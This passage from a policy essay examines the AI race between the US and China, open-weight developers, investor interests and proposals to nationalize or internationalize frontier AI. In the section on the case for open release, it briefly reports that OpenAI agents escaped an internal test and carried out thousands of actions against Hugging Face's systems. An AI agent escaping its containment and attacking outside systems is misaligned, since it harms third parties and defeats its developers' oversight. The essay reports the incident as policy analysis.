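In 2025 OpenAI said that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". In early 2026 the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of about seven months since 2023. In July 2026 the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that Chinese open-weight models were closing the gap. The best of these models were still some months behind in late 2026.

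Comparisons of public models may understate the American lead, because companies sometimes hold back their strongest models. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had found security flaws unnoticed for almost two decades. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but much less is known about them.

The premise that China will not stop therefore looks sound, at least while the United States is racing. But the trillion dollars Kaplan expected China to invest by 2030 is less alarming beside what American companies spend. Five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expected that to rise by 75% in 2026, according to ABC News. The two years would total about $1.1 trillion. The comparison is rough, since not all of the American spending is for AI and a dollar may buy more in China.

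The premise that one-sided rules forfeit the lead is weaker. Suppose Calder is seven months ahead of Lanting. A 30-day review before each release would cut its lead in released models to about six months but no further, because Calder could keep training during the review. A rule that slowed Calder's research by 10% would shrink the lead more in the long run, since Lanting would gain a month every ten months, but Lanting would still need almost six years to catch up.

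Both estimates assume the two companies otherwise keep their present speeds. If AI began to improve itself, a month could matter much more. Lanting could also catch up sooner by distilling Calder's models. A complete unilateral halt would use up the lead in seven months. The race argument is therefore strong against a long unilateral halt but weak against a month of testing. Companies have used it against rules much milder than a halt.

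### Whether the companies would slow down if China did

A company that races only because China does should be willing to slow down if China slows down. Several leaders have said something close to this. Hassabis said he would advocate a pause if every other company joined, and Anthropic has asked for a way for the leading developers to pause together. In July 2026 Altman told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest" and that OpenAI had helped write *Pacing the Frontier*, Axios reported.

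No leading company appears to have turned this into an offer China could accept, such as a promise to stop at a specified level if Chinese developers stopped there too and inspectors confirmed it. Huang, Kaplan and Smith have talked about competing and winning, but not about conditions under which both sides might slow down.

China is also only part of the reason the companies race. If Lanting stopped tomorrow, Calder would still have to keep up with its American competitors. The US government could address that with a law binding all of them, and it wouldn't need China's consent while the American lead lasted. A company that opposed even this law after China had slowed down would be racing for market share.

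The companies also disagree about what a lead is for. Google came closest to citing the race as an argument against international limits in general when it said in 2025 that governments should not put checkpoints on model development. Amodei thinks a lead makes an agreement with China more likely, because it gives democracies something to bargain with. This is plausible, since a country that is behind has more reason to settle. But China could decide to improve its own position before negotiating, and if both governments wait until they are stronger, they will not negotiate at all. The companies do not appear to have said how large a lead would be enough, and without a figure, "lead first, then negotiate" can justify racing indefinitely.

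### Whether the companies help create the race

Critics reply that companies help create the race they describe. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* pointed out that OpenAI and Meta used the success of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, to justify policies they already wanted. Platformer thought it absurd to suggest that the United States would immediately lose if its companies had to pay for data. Meta told the White House that open-source models were essential to beating China, but did not mention that researchers had used its own open-weight model to build applications for the Chinese military.

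If China had no AI industry, OpenAI would still want free training data, and Google would still prefer one national law to fifty state laws. The race with China is a convenient argument for these policies, but it is the real reason for Anthropic's request for chip controls, which would otherwise make no sense.

The more serious criticism is that each side's preparations convince the other that it cannot stop. OpenAI cited China's goal of leading by 2030 as a reason for Washington to hurry. A Chinese official could make the same argument by citing OpenAI's submission, which opens with Trump's commitment to American "global dominance". Some of OpenAI's researchers worry about this. Alex Zhao, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

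The companies encouraged the Trump administration's goal of AI dominance when they could have argued for talks with China. The administration had adopted that goal before the companies wrote to it, and Beijing would probably pursue advanced AI even if they never mentioned China.

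## Chinese, European and open-weight developers

Chinese AI developers compete with one another, although the race argument treats them as a single competitor. Some have signed safety pledges much like those of American companies. Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their best models, as Mistral does in France. Some people think publishing weights already shares AI among countries better than a treaty would. However, it complicates inspection, because nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded it.

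### What Chinese companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies from several countries promised to set limits on the risks they would accept from their models, and not to develop any model they could not keep within those limits. Zhipu, a Beijing developer that calls itself Z.ai abroad, was the only Chinese company to sign there. That December, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu signed a Chinese counterpart, which had 17 signers in total according to China Daily. The two texts use similar language, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Both commit signers to red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm), openness about what frontier models can do, and internal structures to keep those models secure.

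China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against reading the December pledge as a sign that China and the West now agree. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a company that promises it may mean preventing data leaks or banned content as much as keeping control of a model. Neither pledge provides for foreign inspectors or limits training runs, so both fall under shared standards, the mildest degree of internationalization.

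The companies have done little to show that they keep these promises. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signers of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, that compliance elsewhere was patchy, and that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of Chinese commitments. The research firm SemiAnalysis later reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers and found published safety results for only 31, nine of which had them by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The developers may have run other tests privately. A state institute tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated nine medium risk, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that the institute anonymizes most of the results it reports.

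Executives at DeepSeek and Alibaba have given business reasons for releasing their models openly. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage, and that his company's real asset was its team. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that he wanted the company's Qwen models to become the Android of the AI era. Neither man proposed sharing control of AI with other countries. Liang also said that his problem had never been money but the American embargo on advanced chips. A Chinese developer might therefore accept a good deal of inspection in return for chips, if its government let it.

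### How freely they can take a position

The Chinese government has its own policy on internationalizing AI development, but its public positions don't show what Alibaba or Moonshot would prefer. According to ABC News, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, urged countries at the Security Council in September 2026 to promote open-source models and warned against "forcing other countries to take sides". In July, China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reported progress on the worldwide body that Beijing wants.

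The companies' own pledges are only slightly better evidence, because they are made through a state body. The alliance that issued the December 2024 commitments is part of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which also tested the 15 models. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) says CAICT answers to the industry ministry. In November 2026, CAICT also led a pact on AI agents, whose 20 founding organizations include Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Xiaomi. One of the pact's eight measures is to deploy agents faster in factories and commerce.

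The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* finds that the framework Beijing promotes abroad stresses state control and gives little attention to anyone outside government. State media also treat private developers as belonging to the nation. When Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in 2026, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) described it as a member of the "China team".

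All this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that a Chinese company could not do what Amodei did in September, when he asked the Security Council for common standards at the same meeting where the White House rejected new global controls. We can probably infer from a Chinese company's signature what its ministry will allow, but we can infer very little from its silence. This could either hinder or help an agreement, because Lanting could hardly sponsor an inspectorate that Beijing opposed but would also find it hard to block one that Beijing wanted.

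### Mistral and European sovereignty

Mistral sells European governments and companies a capable model that they can run on their own computers without depending on an American supplier, which OpenAI cannot offer. Europeans call this "sovereignty". This selling point explains why Mensch objected to letting American companies own and enforce the world's standards.

In July 2025 he also joined dozens of other European executives in asking the EU to pause parts of its AI Act for two years. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave it a failing grade, along with DeepSeek and xAI, and reported that it was seeking defense partnerships. Some of its employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in a personal capacity, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). Mistral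 seems to want its customers to be independent of the US government, and to be fairly independent of the EU itself.

European politicians have talked for years about a publicly funded "CERN for AI", and what it would mean for Mistral depends on which version they build. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centers for training AI, and compared them to CERN. A center like that would be a partner for Mistral, which could train its models there without buying all the chips itself. If Europe instead built a public laboratory that hired companies to build models for hospitals and ministries, the laboratory would probably be a very good customer for Mistral.

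A laboratory that trained its own frontier model and published it, as CERN publishes its results, would compete with Mistral. Mistral would be less exposed than OpenAI because it already gives away many of its weights and earns money from services around them, so it could sell services around the laboratory's model instead. But a European ministry would have a sovereign model developed without Mistral, and the laboratory would be hiring from the same small pool of researchers.

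Mistral also has reason to examine which countries would belong to any wider project. MacAskill's plan for an Intelsat for AGI names Germany and the Netherlands as founding members, but not France.

### The case for open release

If Lanting published the weights of its newest model, it would still have chosen the training run and employed the researchers, but everyone would have the weights, and anyone with the computers to run the model could make money from it. Kenya's health ministry could train it further on Swahili medical records, keep those records inside the country, and test the model for faults without asking anyone. If the American or Chinese government later objected, the ministry would still have its copy. Anthropic's customers had no such protection in June 2026, when an American order led the company to switch off two models worldwide. Open release doesn't need a treaty, and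 no joint project is likely to spread the use of frontier AI as widely or as soon.

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, the American company that runs the main website for sharing open models, made this argument to the Security Council on the same day that Altman and Amodei spoke there. "The biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI," he said. He was worried that attackers could have better AI than defenders, and that a handful of companies and countries could have far better AI than everybody else. Stanciuc (2026), in *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*, describes the experience behind the speech. In July, OpenAI agents that had escaped from an internal test carried out about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face's systems. Delangue's team tried to use closed frontier models in its defense, but the models' safeguards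 could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the work. The team instead used a version of GLM 5.2 adapted by Nvidia. GLM 5.2 is an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, so Hugging Face could use it without anyone's permission.

Delangue wanted stronger global standards for monitoring AI and disclosing incidents, including a duty to share the complete record of what an escaped agent did. Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026) adds that he wanted outsiders to be able to audit the AI in vital infrastructure. These would be international rules on openness, which a company with closed models would find harder to meet than Hugging Face would.

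The case has some gaps. Open release shares the finished model but leaves the developer to decide whether to train the next one and whether to publish it, and Kenya would have no vote on either decision. Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Just holding them in memory, at one byte each, would take 20 Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes apiece. A government can afford that, but most households and small firms would have to rent the model from a cloud company.

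Dependence can also return in other forms. *Red Lines*, a critical assessment of China's seven leading developers, argues that wide adoption of their models gives Beijing leverage and spreads its ideology and the models' security flaws to foreign systems. Most people also get open models from one site, Hugging Face. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced that Nvidia would buy the site, which hosts more than 3 million models, for $12.93 billion, and promised to keep it open to every model builder and every make of chip. The sale should close in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). If Nvidia broke its promise, other sites could host the same files, so Nvidia would control the most convenient supply of open models but not the only one.

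### The letter and Anthropic's reply

Kimi K3 came close to American frontier models when it appeared in July 2026, and US officials began to consider banning Chinese open-weight models. That alarmed the many American companies that build products on them. On July 24, Microsoft and Nvidia published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which 235 companies had signed by early August, including Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Hugging Face. OpenAI's signature is a little surprising, since two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had put the two companies on the same side. No Chinese developer of open-weight models signed, and it would have been hard for one to do so, because the letter calls on Washington to "extend American technological leadership".

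The letter therefore defends open weights as good for the United States, though most of its arguments would apply to any country. Its signers argue that open models spread access, strengthen competition and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. They ask for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and oppose "premature restrictions" on open models.

Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Three days after the letter, Amodei wrote in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would protect companies like his from competition but do nothing to stop terrorists, since they are unlikely to operate as legitimate American businesses.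 He wanted mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He said testing would have to be global and include China to work. He thought this was possible at least for biological weapons, because China has the same interest in preventing them.

### Inspecting a model that nobody can recall

An IAEA-type agency could still inspect Lanting's data center, because an open model takes as many chips to train as a closed one. But an open model is harder to control after release. If Calder learns that criminals are misusing its closed model, it can cut them off, improve the safeguards or shut the model down. Lanting can do none of this to copies on other people's computers, and users can train the safeguards away. The open-weights letter acknowledges that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace.

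A test before release therefore has to be much more reliable for an open model. Suppose the test misses a dangerous ability in one model out of 20. Calder notices the misuse after two weeks and switches its closed model off, while people keep using copies of Lanting's open model for two years, until something better replaces it. Each closed release then averages 0.1 weeks of danger (0.05 × 2) and each open release 5.2 weeks (0.05 × 104). For the two to be equal, the test could miss a dangerous ability in only one open model in 1,040. This exaggerates the difference somewhat, because thieves can steal closed weights and Calder may not notice the misuse.

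Open weights would also weaken a limit on training. A country outside the agreement could improve Lanting's published model with far fewer chips than Lanting used to train it. An agency that measured computing power would have to include what Lanting had already used, and might never learn of the additional training.

A large advantage of open weights for inspectors is that nobody has to worry about a foreign inspector stealing a model that is already free to download. Any government can test an open Chinese model on its own machines, and governments have already begun to compare Chinese models with American ones. In a British and American study, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in tests of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). But if outsiders first test a model after its release, a bad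 result comes too late for anyone to do much about it.

Supporters of open weights answer that closed models are not safe either, because criminals can breach them and they can fail in ways that outsiders never see. They also argue that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need something as good, and that many independent teams will find more flaws than one company. The attack on Hugging Face supports several of these points, since the attacking agents came from a company with closed models and an open model helped to stop them. But it is a single case, and OpenAI or Anthropic could fix the particular problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted model.

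Amodei points out that the argument is much weaker for biology. A software company can repair a flaw within days, but vaccines against a new virus take far longer to make and distribute, so giving both sides the same model could help the attacker more. Amodei would settle the question by testing each model, which seems right to me, provided someone can hold back a model that fails.

An inspectorate could also ask for releases in stages. Lanting could sell access to a new model, as Calder does, for six months while inspectors watched how people misused it. If nothing alarming happened, Lanting could then publish the weights. Kenya would get its copy six months late, but mistakes could still be reversed during that time. Lanting would lose some of the attention that a free frontier model brings, and would probably want chips or market access in exchange.

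### Who could gain from a joint project

Internationalizing AI development would affect these companies differently from the American ones. A joint project that kept its weights secret and banned frontier training elsewhere would end open release at the frontier. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu would suffer most, since they have little to sell apart from their models and the services built on them. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026, and investors pay such sums for future models. Alibaba would keep its retail and cloud businesses and could rent data centers to the project, while Huawei could sell it chips.

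Those contracts would go to Chinese companies only if China were a full member. MacAskill's plan would let China join, but not as a founder, so its developers might give up frontier research and have little say in who got the contracts. They would do better under an inspectorate that let them keep building and gave them chips for complying.

Mistral has less to lose than the American leaders because it is further from the frontier. In a partnership like Belfield's, it could get a license to adapt a model much stronger than any it could afford to train. It would have good reason to support a European or allied project that rented computing power to it or bought its services, and to oppose one that gave the contract to an American company or published a rival model.

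Hugging Face trains few models of its own, so an international project could hardly displace it as a developer. The company would benefit if the project published its older or smaller models for everyone to adapt. If the project published nothing, the models on Hugging Face's site would slowly fall behind the project's, and the asymmetry Delangue describes would grow under international management.

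## Investors, ownership and the fear of expropriation

The owners of the leading American companies would mostly lose from a joint project, because it would take over the future models they have paid for. But they might lose some of what they own even without a treaty. In 2026, American politicians of both parties talked about the government taking shares in AI companies, and at least one technology executive predicted nationalization. Owners who fear expropriation, in which a state takes a company or most of its value, might accept an international arrangement they would otherwise reject.

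### What the owners have at stake

Anthropic's $1.5 trillion listing was at the low end of what investors expected in October and a quarter below the $2 trillion projected in August, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. It took in another $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The $1.5 trillion valuation equals about 22 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so investors are paying mostly for models Anthropic has yet to build.

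Anthropic also reported an $80.7 billion loss, which was less serious than it looks. Mowshowitz explains that the company had issued debt that holders could exchange for shares, and had to record a loss when the shares rose in value. That debt has in effect already become shares, so its holders now have the same interests as the other owners.

Anthropic's commitments to suppliers are a bigger burden. Mowshowitz puts its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it has on hand. A month earlier, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) gave a much lower figure, so either the total is growing fast or the two counts include different things. If a treaty stopped Anthropic from training larger models, the company might still owe much of this money.

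Suppliers and shareholders could therefore want different things from a treaty. If a joint project rented the data centers that cloud companies had built for Calder, those companies and their lenders could still get most of their money, but Calder's shareholders would not. Amazon and Google are both suppliers and shareholders in Anthropic's case, since they sell it computing power and together own 28% of its stock.

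OpenAI's investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026. It was still losing money and was projected to lose $14 billion that year, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A company in that position needs investors to keep believing in its future models. Serious talk of a treaty could make it harder to raise money long before any government signed one.

### What Anthropic told investors about governments

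A company that sells shares to the American public has to describe the main risks to its business. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's list includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also warned that its views on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

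Anthropic's filing presents forced limits mainly as a competitive problem. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned that tighter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors elsewhere grow faster, that new American rules could limit where it deploys its models, and that Beijing might respond with its own restrictions. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will pace its development only if the whole industry does, that its core plan is recursive self-improvement, and that it will lose to its competitors if it doesn't achieve this. On this reading, the "speed limits" that Amodei wants in law would affect the core plan that investors were buying into.

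Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, thinks the filing may not mention nationalization, including the risk that the US government could take control of the company for much less than its market value. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a long list is weak evidence of what the managers fear. But if a list that includes human extinction leaves out seizure, the lawyers probably thought seizure was very unlikely.

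### What the US government could take, and at what price

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Porcaro explains that the clause does little to limit what the government can take, which includes patents and corporate stock. Courts usually set compensation at the market price. At that price, taking Anthropic would cost about a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year.

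The president probably could not order such a seizure alone. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills because Congress had not authorized it.

Porcaro gives the example of a company with 100 million shares that trade at $2 each. The government could take them all for $200 million, though shareholders might demand more in court. But if the government first restricted the company's exports and the shares fell to $1.20, it would pay only $120 million. Courts ignore a fall in value that the planned seizure itself causes, but shareholders would have to prove that the restriction was part of the plan.

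A government could also take control of Anthropic by taking only the shares that elect its board. According to Anthropic's filing, the founders' single share and the stock held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust together carry the power to elect all seven directors, but no right to profits. Courts measure compensation by what the owner loses rather than what the government gains, and shares with no claim on profits have no obvious price. The public shareholders would keep their stock, but its value would depend on how the government ran the company, and it is unclear whether a court would award them anything.

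Regulation usually requires no compensation, even when it destroys a business. After Kansas banned alcohol in the 1880s, Peter Mugler's brewery fell in value from $10,000 to at most $2,500. The Supreme Court ruled in 1887 that Kansas owed him nothing, because it had stopped a harmful use of his property without taking the property itself. Since *Penn Central* (1978), a case about building over a railroad station in New York, courts have weighed how much value a rule destroys, how much it upsets investors' reasonable expectations, and what kind of government action it is.

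The Constitution protects owners better against losing their existing weights than against losing the right to train new ones. A ban on frontier training would probably resemble the Kansas law more than a seizure, because its purpose would be to prevent harm. Investors who bought Anthropic's stock after reading its warnings about regulation would also struggle to argue that a new rule had upset their expectations. The government would more likely have to pay if it took Calder's weights and gave them to a joint project, because model weights are probably trade secrets, which the Court ruled in 1984 can count as property.

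The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president some control over companies without ownership. The government can use it to make companies disclose their capabilities and put government orders ahead of other customers', in extreme cases at controlled prices. The original act also allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The Pentagon has threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which Cassel's *Sam Altman wonders* describes as a kind of "soft nationalization".

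The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a federal commission ownership of all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could make it. It also revoked patents on nuclear weapons and on making fissionable material, with compensation for the patent holders. Congress did not let private companies own reactors until 1954. The Act is the clearest American precedent for nationalizing a whole technology, but it cost little because the government had already paid for nearly everything during the war. Nationalizing AI would mean buying out or dispossessing some of the world's most valuable companies.

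The act also cut Britain off from nuclear technology it had helped develop, although Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in writing to continue cooperating after the war. A government that nationalized frontier AI might also refuse to share it.

### The 2026 proposals for public stakes

OpenAI helped start the debate about public ownership. In April 2026 it proposed a public wealth fund that would give Americans a share of the growth AI produces. Lichtenberg reports that Altman had also privately suggested a government stake to officials well before Senator Bernie Sanders proposed one.

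Sanders announced his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 2. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, vote them, appoint directors and pay dividends to Americans. His office valued the fund at $7 trillion and expected it to pay everyone $1,000 a year, according to Tom's Hardware. That would cost about $340 billion a year, or roughly 5% of the fund's value. Companies still spending heavily on data centers seldom pay dividends on that scale, so the fund might have to sell shares to cover the payments.

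This plan is worse for owners than a seizure at market price, because a tax requires no compensation. Half of Anthropic would be worth $750 billion at its listing price.

Three days later, President Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Musk's AI business. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) said he was motivated by profit rather than populism. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated that his administration already had stakes in about 20 companies, including Intel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put any AI shares into savings accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, according to Semafor's *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies*.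 They had not decided when Semafor published its report.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). He also warned that nationalization would speed up a merger of corporate and government power, and that beating China would be no victory if the United States ended up with a Chinese-style social credit system. A joint project raises the same worry, though less so if no single government controls it.

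In July the Financial Times reported that Altman had discussed giving the government 5% of OpenAI. That would have been worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*. OpenAI executives reportedly suggested that other leading developers could give similar stakes, but there was no sign that any had agreed. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that the deal would probably need an act of Congress. Some investors thought it looked like a publicity stunt, and one who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" to gain the administration's favor.

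Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) described Anthropic as "sitting it out", and CNBC reported that the company had not discussed a stake with the administration. Anthropic does support spreading the gains from AI, and has proposed "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", which would give people investments of their own, with priority for those whose jobs are most exposed to AI. Owners could accept these accounts more easily than a government shareholder, because the accounts need not give the government any shareholder votes.

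Company leaders disagree about how likely nationalization is. Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, said he had been telling other chief executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized". Altman has said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. But Futurism quotes him as saying that nationalization "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory".

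In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that commercial pressure has turned both developers away from the public interest, but they would nationalize the companies only if the markets reject them. Anthropic's successful listing means this condition does not currently apply to it. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks outright seizure is unlikely in most democracies and that nationalization usually begins with equity stakes, subsidies and export controls. If so, owners have more reason to worry about a series of small measures, each of which they might accept, than about a single dramatic law.

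Public ownership could help or hinder an international agreement. If the US government held half the voting shares, it could itself offer the companies to a joint project, with less need to persuade their founders. But the government would also lose money if the project shared the profits with other countries. Once Americans were getting $1,000 a year from the fund, a senator who voted to share that income with foreigners would have to justify the vote to constituents.

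### Bostrom's alternative to nationalization

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes sharing AGI through worldwide ownership of the companies that build it, with each company regulated by its home country. He thinks the current system is already close to this, and that an important use of the model is to show what nationalization would destroy.

His main example is a single American company, AGI Corp, although the model also allows several competing companies. Anyone in the world could buy its shares, including foreign governments and investors from rival countries, up to a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. Charities that aim to benefit all of humanity would ideally own a significant part. Governments could help AGI Corp get ahead by subsidizing it or limiting its competitors' access to chips, and it could buy those competitors.

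The shares would come in three classes, all with a right to profits. In Bostrom's illustration, Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares ten and Class C shares 1,000. Everyone could buy Class A, but only citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy Class B or C. Founders and other key parties might receive Class C.

If Class C shares made up 0.1% of all shares and the rest were Class A, the Class C shares would carry about half the votes. Chinese investors who owned 20% of AGI Corp through Class A shares would then get a fifth of the profits but only a tenth of the votes. Washington might want this, but it would give Beijing less reason to rely on AGI Corp instead of its own developers.

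### How AGI Corp would resist expropriation

Foreign owners would need to trust that the United States would not take AGI Corp once it succeeded. Bostrom proposes that American leaders promise not to nationalize it, tax away its value or force foreign investors to sell, ideally in laws and treaties. AGI Corp could hold some of its intellectual property through companies abroad, as multinationals already do to protect themselves from unstable governments. It could also put data centers and model weights in several countries, so that the US government could not seize everything at once.

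He also suggests giving foreign governments a way to switch off the American data centers. For example, six countries could each hold a cryptographic key, and the data centers would run only while they received signed messages from at least three of them. If the United States broke its promises, four of the countries could stop AGI Corp by withholding their messages, but no single government could do so alone.

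A more ordinary protection against expropriation is the self-interest of shareholders. If senators, pension funds, rich families and foreign governments all owned shares, they would have a financial reason to oppose seizure. Defense contractors such as Lockheed Martin protect themselves in a similar way by spreading factories across politically important districts. Bostrom notes that AI companies can't easily copy this, because they employ few people relative to their value and many people may blame them for lost jobs. They would have to rely on broad share ownership instead.

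The US government could still stop AGI Corp from releasing a model or order it to suspend development. Bostrom's proposal thus requires both the company and the government to agree before a dangerous project goes ahead, whereas a nationalized project needs only the government's agreement.

### Whether it would be fairer than nationalization

Bostrom argues that nationalization would spread the gains from AGI less equally than the stock market would. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide and about 0.96 for a project the US government owned on behalf of its citizens.

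Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. If they all had equal shares and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042 = 0.958, which is the second figure. Bostrom thinks this makes nationalization look more equal than it would be, because real influence over a secret government project would be far from equal even among Americans.

The figure for stocks is much less certain. Bostrom starts from a coefficient of 0.89 for all wealth and raises it slightly because rich people own a larger share of stocks than of other wealth. But many people own no stocks, which can raise the coefficient quickly. If 80% of people own none and the coefficient among the remaining 20% is 0.8, the coefficient for everyone is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, the same as under nationalization. The result depends on how many people hold stocks through pensions and funds, which he does not estimate.

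Even if his figure for the whole stock market is right, it may not apply to AI companies. Founders, employees and early investors own a large part of these companies, and they would be selling to the public at a price that already reflects high expectations. Votes are even more concentrated than ownership. Anthropic's co-founders will keep their majority of the general vote however many people buy its shares.

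Two of Bostrom's points hold despite these problems. An American project would exclude 95.8% of the world, while some people in almost every country could own shares in AGI Corp. Governments would also tax the profits and spend some of the money on people who own no stock. However, the company's home country would collect most of the corporate tax, and Bostrom acknowledges that other governments might therefore prefer an Intelsat-type project.

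### Whether governments would keep the bargain

Bostrom rightly says that his model uses property rights people already trust and that it could start immediately, whereas a CERN-type project would need a treaty, public money and new institutions. The Fifth Amendment also protects foreign shareholders in American courts, while Congress can override a treaty in those courts by passing a later law.

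Some of the protections look hard to obtain, though. The US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, so it would probably not let AGI Corp store its best weights abroad or give foreign governments a switch for its data centers. A promise not to nationalize AGI Corp would also become less reliable as the company's profits and military importance grew, because the temptation to seize it would grow too and a later Congress could change an ordinary law.

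Another objection is that the model would unfairly protect a potentially enormous windfall for founders and early investors, some of whom may have made the world more dangerous by racing. Governments could still tax them heavily, as long as the rate stayed well short of confiscation.

Bostrom does not expect his model to persuade China to give up its own AI program. He thinks shares might make the program slightly less urgent, and might have a larger effect if everyone came to see the race as extremely dangerous. He also concedes that China might be more willing to stop for a project that governments ran jointly than for an American corporation.

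Wide ownership could also make an agreement harder to reach. A senator or pension fund that owned shares in AGI Corp would defend it against seizure, but might also oppose an inspector trying to delay its next model by six months. Bostrom's model is compatible with international safety rules, but it would increase the number of powerful people who lose money when those rules restrict the company. He expects AI companies to prefer his model to a joint project, which might offer them only contract work.

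### When owners would prefer a treaty

Suppose an investor's stake in Calder would be worth 1,000 if no government ever seized the company. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the US government will seize it and pay 40% of its value. If she waits, the expected value of her stake is 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 400 = 820. A treaty that guaranteed her 850, in cash or in shares of a joint project, would be better than waiting.

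If she thinks the chance of seizure is only 5%, waiting is worth 0.95 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 400 = 970, so she should turn down the 850. Fear of her own government can therefore lead her to support an international project she would otherwise oppose. A treaty looks much more attractive under Karp's view of the future than under Altman's.

The offer still has to be generous. In MacAskill's plan, private investors could own at most 23% of the project. Suppose they got that share for free, and the project was worth as much as all the companies it replaced. Investors as a group would get 230 for every 1,000 they now own. Even if their companies were otherwise certain to be seized, they would do better to refuse the offer and take the 400 in compensation. At a 30% chance of seizure, the project would have to be worth about 3.6 times as much as the separate companies for investors to break even. A project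 with a monopoly on AGI might be worth that, but MacAskill would also make investors pay for their shares.

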